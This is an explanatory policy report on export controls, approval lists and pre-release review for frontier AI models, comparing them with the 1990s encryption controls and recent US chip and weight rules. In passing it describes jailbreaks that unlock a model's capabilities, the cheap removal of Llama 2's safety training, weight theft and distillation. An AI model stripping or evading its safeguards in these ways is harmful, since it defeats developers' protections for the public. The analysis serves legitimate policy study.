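# Can export controls and approved-customer lists restrain advanced AI capabilities?

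## How access to an AI model can be restricted, and what each restriction assumes

Export controls and approval lists are two ways to limit who can use an advanced AI model. An export control requires a government license before an item, a piece of software or a technology goes to a foreign place or person. An approval list names the customers who may use a model before the public, or instead of it. Governments and developers use both to try to keep dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software, away from people who would misuse them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the issue became urgent in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign person could use its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

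### What a model is, and what its developer keeps after release

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and training sets them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a very large body of data. Post-training refines the model with narrower datasets and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a file, and anyone who has it can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training again.

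To turn a model's weights into a working product, developers add filters, an interface, web access and "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model plan, pursue goals and act on other systems. The same weights can therefore do more or less depending on the software around them.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and answers requests over the internet, through a chat application or a programming interface (an API) on which other companies build. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the developer can still do after launch: monitor use, cap the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke an account, withdraw the model, or update its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. The developer cannot take back an answer it has already delivered, and it cannot respond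 to a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) until someone notices it. It also has to protect the weights from theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. It isn't necessarily open source, since developers often withhold the training data and code, but the weights are enough to run and alter the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes such releases as having "no undo button". A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users but not people who have already saved the file. The developer can publish a patched version but cannot make people install it. License terms are also hard to enforce.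 Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use despite an explicit prohibition. Safeguards can be removed cheaply as well. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

Safety work on an open-weight model has to happen before release, for instance by filtering harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. People who can download a model may still be unable to use it. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running its open-weight Kimi K3, and that even removable safeguards can deter people without much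 skill.

### Export controls, approval lists and pre-release review

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses by enforcing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS (2024) explains in its guidance to industry that whether an export needs a license under these rules depends on the item, its destination, its end use and its end user. The exporter must meet any license requirement before the transfer.

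Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, "export" includes shipping items abroad and also giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, such as a foreign engineer working in California. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

BIS can also impose a license requirement without publishing a rule, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter that specifies the items or transactions covered. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and binds only its recipient. Ignoring it carries the same penalties as violating any other license requirement. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that such letters covered items that were not on any control list and could leave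 a competitor unrestricted.

Approval lists are usually imposed by the developer, sometimes at a government's request. A list takes effect when the developer first gives outsiders access to the model, and it excludes everyone not on it, at home as well as abroad. The usual justification is that it helps defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, warns that defenders often adopt new tools later than attackers do, so earlier access would offset that delay. Commey's objection concerns the defenders left off the list. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model, while a hospital or a volunteer maintaining open-source software often cannot. Where that is so, the list delays these defenders more than well-resourced attackers, though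 it may still stop opportunistic attackers who have no other way to get access.

Pre-release review is government testing of a model before the developer offers it to the public. The developer still decides whether to release the model, unless a law gives the government a veto. The US process set up in June 2026 is voluntary and explicitly creates no licensing requirement, according to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer. Review can find dangers before release, which matters most for open-weight models because their weights cannot be recalled afterwards. However, Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning to Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Woodward and Rogoyski add that focusing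 on the terms of public release overlooks what developers do with their models internally.

### Five places where the capability may sit

A restriction can work only if it applies where the capability is. The capability could be in at least five places, and export controls and approved-customer lists cover some of them better than others.

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the actual technology item. But the weights of a closed model never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect the developer's foreign employees rather than ordinary customers. Some of those employees may be the people best placed to fix the model's safeguards.

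Chips are physical, which makes controls on them easier to enforce. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist and inspectors can track inventories by serial number. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Controls on them can slow the training of a future model, but they don't restrict access to weights that have already been published.

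If the capability is provided through a hosted service, the customer never possesses the model, so the restriction has to block access to it while it runs elsewhere. The developer can do this by closing accounts. Whether BIS can do it through export law is contested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry has relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred.

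Outputs are a separate point of control because the customer keeps them. Working attack code is dangerous in itself, and Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers it. A developer can also use outputs in bulk for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires some of the original model's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this risk makes mere access equivalent to releasing the model. The EAR excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

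The remaining things to restrict are people's know-how and the tools they build around a model. Export law can apply to conversations. *Deemed Export*, a page from the US physics laboratory SLAC, counts oral exchanges and some hands-on training as releases of technology. But BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, and researchers keep what they know when they change jobs, even if license requirements apply. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the movement of experts to make controls largely ineffective over time.

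| Where the capability sits | Export controls | Approval list | Pre-release review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Apply when the file goes abroad or to a foreign person | Little effect if the developer keeps the file | Can prompt a developer not to publish them |
| Chips | Apply to each shipment | No effect | No effect |
| Hosted service | Legally disputed | Applies directly | Applies before launch |
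| Outputs | Arguable for particular content | Limits who can collect them | Tests what the safeguards let through |
| Know-how and tools | Apply to controlled technology, not to published research | Little effect | Little effect, unless testers use the same tools |

### Four conditions for holding a capability back

These restrictions can work only if few parties hold the capability. A government can give orders to a handful of firms on its own territory but not to firms in other countries, and the rule fails if even one holder outside its reach publishes the model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows. Woodward and Rogoyski still count only a small number of frontier firms, all based in the US and China. The small number makes a US rule more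 feasible, but the rule cannot bind the firms in China.

The holders must also be able to identify their users. A rule about foreign persons requires a developer to know each user's citizenship or residence status, but Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality. An approval list of a few dozen institutions is easier to enforce, although the developer then depends on each institution to know which people are using the model.

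Restrictions also assume that the ability cannot be copied cheaply. Theft, leaks, distillation and the passage of time all let someone acquire it without repeating the original investment. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. The cost of building the best model in the world keeps rising, so a policy aimed at the leading developers can rely on monitoring large, visible assets, such as clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The cost of matching a given level of performance, however, falls steeply once someone has reached it. Stopping a novice from attacking a power grid means restricting a fixed level of ability, and Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. On that argument, chip controls are realistic against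 rival frontier developers but useless against someone with eight processors in a basement.

Most restrictions therefore delay access to a capability at best, so the lead time must be long enough to be useful. Lead time is the interval between when a capability first appears in a restricted model and when it becomes available outside the restriction. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and is mostly concerned with how people use it, which can include repairs and emergency planning that don't involve AI.

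### Lead time: a worked example

In month 0 of a hypothetical timeline, a developer gives selected defenders a model that finds software flaws. In month 3, it releases a hosted version with safeguards to the public. In month 8, another developer publishes an equivalent open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

The lead time here is eight months if the public version's safeguards hold, but three if someone finds a jailbreak on launch day that unlocks the full capability. Defenders who need six months to find flaws, fix them and distribute the repairs would finish with two months to spare if they had eight months. If they had three, they would be exposed for the last three months of the work.

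If a copy of the weights leaks at month 2, the defenders' lead over anyone who obtains it drops to two months, and the developer's plans for month 3 no longer affect that person. If nothing leaks but the defenders need ten months because their systems are old or cannot go offline, they are still exposed for two months, even though the restriction works as designed.

| Time needed for repairs | Equivalent appears at month 8 | Copy leaks at month 2 |
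|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Finished two months early | Exposed for four months |
| 10 months | Exposed for two months | Exposed for eight months |

Real dates are uncertain, and Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes in time. Let μ be the rate at which defenders complete their repairs, λ the rate at which adversaries acquire a substitute, and τ the date of an unrestricted public release. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the chance is

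μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose the invented numbers are averages, and the scheduled release is left out on the assumption that the public version's safeguards hold. Defenders who average six months then beat adversaries who average eight only 57 percent of the time, despite having two months to spare on average. If the defenders average ten months, they win 44 percent of the time. If leaks cut the adversaries' average to two months, those figures fall to 25 and 17 percent. The odds are worse still in Commey's own example, where defenders average two years and adversaries three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited window would do hardly better.

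Nobody yet knows the values of μ and λ. The nearest public measurement, which Commey takes from the UK AI Security Institute, is the gap between the release dates of closed systems and those of leading open-weight systems that perform comparably on cyber tasks. By July 2026 this gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. It doesn't measure how long a particular adversary needs to obtain a good enough substitute or how long a particular hospital needs to install the fix, and Commey lists both times as unmeasured.

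## The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has used export law before to control encryption software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of history, its main users were governments and armies. By the 1990s, software companies wanted to build it into browsers and email, but American law still treated it as a weapon.

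### Encryption as a munition

Products that used encryption to keep information secret were on the US Munitions List. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a company with a foreign customer had to apply to the State Department for a license. The department had no deadline, could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest, and did not have to defend its decision in court. A license covered a particular recipient and particular uses, and the exporter had to write those limits into the sales contract.

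A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, and its length is the number of bits in it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 128-bit key about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Companies could avoid most of the licensing by selling weak encryption. From 1992, mass-market software with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. If the software used public-key encryption to exchange those keys, the public keys could be at most 512 bits long. (The two limits are not comparable, because an attacker breaks a 512-bit RSA key by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key.) The council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. Vendors made a strong version for Americans and a weak "export" version for everyone else.

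The export version was soon broken. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations to break a message from Netscape's order form, encrypted with a 40-bit key, in eight days. The following January an MIT undergraduate did the same just as quickly on a single $83,000 computer.

The system also had something like an approved-customer list. Banks and the foreign offices of American firms could generally get licenses for stronger products. Browser makers later built this distinction into their software. An export browser switched to 128-bit keys when it received a special certificate, which at first only financial institutions could obtain.

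### How strong encryption spread anyway

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had exported a munition without a license. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

People could also get around the controls by printing source code in books. In 1994 the State Department ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a license. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

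Foreign companies were also developing their own encryption products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms, and the survey found foreign quality comparable to American quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. The count also does not measure how many people used each product. The survey repeats a more telling example. Brokat, a German firm, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and by 1998 it had half the European market.

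### Bernstein's lawsuit and the retreat to 2000

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he needed a license for the academic paper, the source code and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore treated the requirement to get a license before publication as a prior restraint on speech, and found it unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to judicial review. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and did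 not hold that all software is expressive. But it upheld the lower court's ruling against the encryption rules as a whole, including the parts on object code, because it could not separate the rules on source code from the rest without rewriting the regulations.

The decision lasted less than five months, though people often cite it as if it had settled the matter. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before that rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET that a judge dismissed the case in October 2003 after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce parts of the remaining rules. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, said the case had ended "for now".

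The main relaxations came in steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys moves to the Commerce Department's list |
| Early 1996 | Travelers may take encryption products abroad temporarily for their own use |
| End of 1996 | Commerce takes over licensing of non-military encryption; companies may export 56-bit products if they commit to "key recovery", a way for authorities to obtain keys |
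| End of 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products without that commitment |
| January 2000 | Companies may export retail products of any key length to most countries after a one-time review; publishers of freely available source code need only notify the government |

Some controls survived. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* still lists license requirements for codebreaking tools and for products built to accept customized encryption.

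### Did the controls fail?

Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls struggle against software that anyone can copy and share for almost nothing. This is hard to dispute as a description of who could get strong encryption by 1999, but whether the encryption controls are a fair test depends on what they were for. The National Research Council concluded from talks with senior officials that one main purpose was to delay the spread of strong encryption. Those officials already accepted that intelligence agencies would lose access to foreign communications in the long run.

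The controls look better when judged as a delay. The council found that they had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made over half of the world's information-technology sales, the controls clearly limited their exports of encryption, and few foreign firms sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. Foreigners could download PGP, but most people used the encryption that came with their browser, which was 40-bit for years.

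The size of the delay is unknown. As the council pointed out, few people used encryption even in the United States, where no export rule stopped them, so some of the low use abroad must have come from lack of interest. The controls also worked worst against major powers, the targets that mattered most to intelligence agencies, because those countries used encryption they had developed themselves, some of it practically unbreakable.

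Americans lost some security too. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, removed its encryption code to avoid trouble with the export rules, although the rules were supposed to exempt identity checks. One company told the council that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product for similar reasons.

After 2000, the U.S. Department of Commerce continued to defend the approach, arguing that controls could be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. That was a reasonable argument about defaults in commercial products, but it did not cover free software, and the American share was not permanent. Foreign products made up about 41 percent of the 1,619 in the December 1997 count and 63 percent of the 865 in Schneier on Security's 2016 *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*. The two surveys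 used different methods, so the comparison is rough.

### The security cost of leftover export ciphers

Web servers in the 1990s had to support both strong encryption and the weaker export-grade kind, because browsers using either might connect. After 2000 nobody needed the export-grade kind, but many servers still supported it.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains the steps. A browser requests ordinary encryption from a server. An attacker who controls the connection changes the request to export grade, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it did not request one. The attacker can then factor the key and read or alter the traffic. Factoring one took about seven and a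 half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key until they were restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and break many connections.

Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that 36.7 percent of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys on the day the attack was announced. That share later fell to 6.5 percent. The National Security Agency's own website was also affected.

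Logjam followed two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* describes how it forced a similar downgrade on Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on a key, through a flaw in the web's encryption protocol itself rather than in particular browsers. The researchers found 8.4 percent of the top million sites' secure servers vulnerable. Most of these relied on one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of computation for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Threatpost counted a third such attack within a year of FREAK. Fifteen years after the government had dropped the key-length limits, they were still exposing people to attack, including Americans, whom the limits had never covered.

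### From COCOM to the intrusion-software rule

During the Cold War, the United States coordinated its export controls, including those on encryption, with its allies through COCOM, a committee of Western nations and Japan that tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Eastern bloc. COCOM disbanded in March 1994, as the National Research Council notes. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and had 41 member states by 2015. Members agree on a common list of goods and technologies to control, but each has to put the list into its own law.

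In December 2013 the members added controls on tools for "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a device's protections to extract data or take control. According to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, the controls were meant to cover the systems, software and technology specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The aim was to make surveillance and attack tools harder for abusive buyers to obtain.

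The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed an American version that May, and security researchers objected strongly. The digital-rights group EFF argued that researchers prove a flaw is real with the same tools that others use to build an attack for sale. It added that Britain's version did not try to control exploits. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the agency that the wording was overbroad and vague, and would harm American defenders. Privacy International, which also wanted surveillance exports controlled, read the text differently. It argued in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the proposed rules placed no restrictions on researching, developing or selling exploits. Such a basic disagreement between two groups with similar sympathies suggests that Bratus was right about the vagueness.

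The agency scrapped its plan within months, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) reports, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the software control, replacing "operation" and "communication" with "command and control". The United States adopted a version in 2021, with a license exception for many cybersecurity exports. Much of the eight years since the original agreement had been spent separating attackers' tools from defenders'. AI models that find and exploit software flaws raise the same difficulty.

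### How far the analogy with AI models goes

Encryption software and frontier models differ most clearly in the cost of making the first copy. Bernstein devised Snuffle as a student, and Zimmermann wrote the first PGP largely by himself. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs for frontier models to pass a billion dollars by 2027, so a government has far fewer producers to watch. This advantage is smaller for the fixed levels of ability that Toner describes. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed to reach a given level about every eight months, and that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. That is still far more than a graduate student could afford, but a company or a government could pay it.

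An AI model's size does little to prevent its spread. The encryption program PGP fitted in a book, which could be scanned back into a computer. Kimi K3, the open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill roughly a billion printed pages, too many to scan, but a one-gigabit internet connection could download the file in a little over six hours.

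Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Strong encryption ran on the same personal computers as weak encryption, whereas a model like Kimi K3 needs dozens of accelerator chips. Chip controls can therefore limit who runs the largest open models, a kind of limit that had no parallel in the 1990s. They do much less to limit who runs smaller ones. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free tools already let people run compressed open-weight models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can monitor them.

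A published encryption method also gave away more than a paper on training a frontier model does. A competent programmer could turn the method into a working program, which is why the State Department wanted to license Bernstein's paper as well as his code. A paper on training a frontier model doesn't give its readers the data, chips or money they would need. Publishing the weights does give the capability to people who can run them, but it may not get the same legal protection. The Bernstein majority relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read. Nobody reads a file of weights that way, so the argument for treating it as speech looks weaker. The opinion was also withdrawn, which weakens the argument further.

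The analogy with encryption mostly holds for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights or published source code. Hardware is the main reason the analogy is imperfect.

The comparison with encryption controls fails at its central point for hosted models, because customers never receive a copy that they could pass on. Woodward and Rogoyski contrast COCOM, which restricted machines and blueprints, with the June 2026 order, which restricted access to a running service. A developer can also retire a weak or dangerous version of a hosted model everywhere at once, which nobody could do with export ciphers.

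Two of the old problems remain even there. One is telling foreigners from Americans. Netscape tried to do this by checking internet addresses on its download site, but according to Cryptography Engineering, users abroad easily got around the checks. The other is that customers who cannot rely on an American product look for a substitute, as Brokat's banks did and as governments did when they built their own satellite-navigation systems.

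## US controls on AI chips and, in 2025, on model weights

The United States began restricting AI exports in October 2022, starting with chips, which have few of the properties that made encryption hard to contain. Nobody can rebuild a chip from a printed book, and very few companies can make an advanced one. Nvidia's H200, the chip most in dispute in 2026, comes from TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Developers also need many chips to train a leading model, so restricting large quantities can slow them down.

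The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made in Taiwan. It covers an item made abroad if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as makers of advanced chips generally do.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2024

The first rule, in October 2022, covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It targeted China's armed forces and intelligence services, which BIS thought would use AI to design weapons, speed up military decisions and watch citizens. BIS believed that even small numbers of chips would help a foreign military, so it controlled small sales as well as large ones.

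BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to define which chips count as advanced. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both perform just under 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives them a TPP of about 15,800.

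Companies can design around a technical limit. The 2022 rule also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS changed the parameters to cover these chips. It added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, which makes it harder to replace one controlled chip with several smaller ones. It also extended the controls to more countries and began to require licenses for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and on more chipmaking tools.

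### The January 2026 rule on the H200

Until 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants should expect a refusal. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and kept the presumption of denial for faster chips.

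Case-by-case review came with conditions:

- **Volume.** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Supply.** The exporter must show that American orders will not wait longer, and that the sale will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- **Customer checks.** The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep out unauthorized remote users. The application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
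- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the United States. It may test a sample that it picks from each batch.

The volume cap depends on US sales, so it does not limit China to a fixed amount of computing power. If Nvidia sells a million H200s in the United States, it may apply to send 500,000 to China. Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them.

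BIS eased the policy only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, even though the chips would have been farther from the Chinese military.

The Commerce Department was keen to issue the licenses. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster. But *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, even though more Chinese companies had licenses. Beijing was increasingly the obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries that August. Each buyer's American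 license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

By November the United States had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to Reuters, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia also left Chinese data-center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

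The estimate of 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, which would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia booked most of the stockpile at another time, or the estimate is too high. Even a much smaller stockpile would mean that China's import policy was keeping out more H200s than American licensing was.

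### The Diffusion framework and its country groups

A year before the H200 rule, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a far broader rule. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and, for the first time, a license to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. Jake Sullivan, then the national security advisor, said in a BIS press release that the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries.

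BIS then relaxed the worldwide requirement for some countries and not others. People usually describe the result as three tiers:

| Destination | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No license for most companies based there, if they certify that they follow the rules | No license, if the recipient has set up specified security measures |
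| Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland | Licenses likely, up to a national cap | Licenses unlikely, except that companies from the first group may hold weights there |
| China, Macau and countries under US arms embargoes | Licenses unlikely | Licenses unlikely |

For countries in the middle group, BIS set the cap at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave security assurances could have the cap doubled. A single buyer could also get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

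Data-center operators that passed a security review could go well beyond the national cap. Their allowance in each country started at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these limits to stay about 12 months behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. This implies that BIS expected a frontier training run at the end of 2026 to use the equivalent of roughly 320,000 H100s.

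### Classification 4E091: the control on weights

BIS created classification number 4E091 on the US control list for model weights. It covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, a threshold that China's draft controls adopted in October 2026. BIS chose training compute because it is a reasonable proxy for performance and because developers, who budget compute before training, know the figure in advance. It did not control smaller models, reasoning that companies already stored such weights all over the world and that foreign developers offered similar models.

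BIS planned to refuse most applications to export weights above the threshold outside the allied group. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained the file through a single leak would have the model's full abilities permanently, and nobody could stop further copies.

The control was narrow in two ways that matter for later cases. It applied to the location of the weights, so foreign customers could still use the most advanced models through apps and APIs. (Whether such remote use can count as an export became a legal dispute in June 2026.) BIS also exempted employees of companies based in the United States or an allied country from the deemed-export requirement, so a foreign engineer at an American developer could work with the weights without a license. But under a new foreign direct product rule, the control also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject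 to US controls.

Open-weight models were exempt regardless of size. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". For example, small research groups use open weights to study safety and build defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to make some of the leading translation apps. The exemption also followed BIS's general practice of not requiring licenses for published material.

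Gomes argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic, because every open-weight model from Llama to DeepSeek qualified automatically. That is a little unfair to BIS, which only meant to preserve the gap between closed models and those anyone could already download. But the exemptions did create a strange incentive, because a developer could publish a frontier model's weights to the whole world without permission but would probably have been refused permission to send them to one customer in India.

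### How the best open model could raise the threshold

The threshold could rise above 10²⁶ operations as open-weight models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. A note in the rule's text therefore excludes from 4E091 any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, as measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

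Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, and matching its benchmark scores would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An American company could then export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, even though that is twice the nominal threshold. In effect, any developer in the world could narrow the US control by publishing a good enough model.

The introduction to the rule describes this exemption as covering closed models that are less powerful than the best open one. The note uses the number of operations instead, which can give a different result. If a company used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that was still less powerful than the best open one, the model would be exempt under the introduction's description but not under the note. The note also does not specify whose training methods determine how many operations it "would take". Exporters could classify their own models or ask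 BIS, with technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to guide them.

Under a separate note, a modified open model would stay exempt, even if the people who modified it kept it private, as long as the further training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the compute figure for the best open model, whichever was higher.

### The decision not to enforce the framework

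Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework. According to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it would rescind the framework, and Kessler had told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. The department promised a formal notice and a replacement rule.

A year later the framework was still in this state. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) referred to a continuing "non-enforcement policy" and reminded exporters that the policy did not cover chips for Chinese companies abroad, because the license requirement for those chips dates from 2023. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, comments that the pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. The control on weights,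 4E091, was therefore never tried, so it shows how officials thought licensing might keep weights from spreading but not whether it does.

### What 10²⁶ operations amounts to

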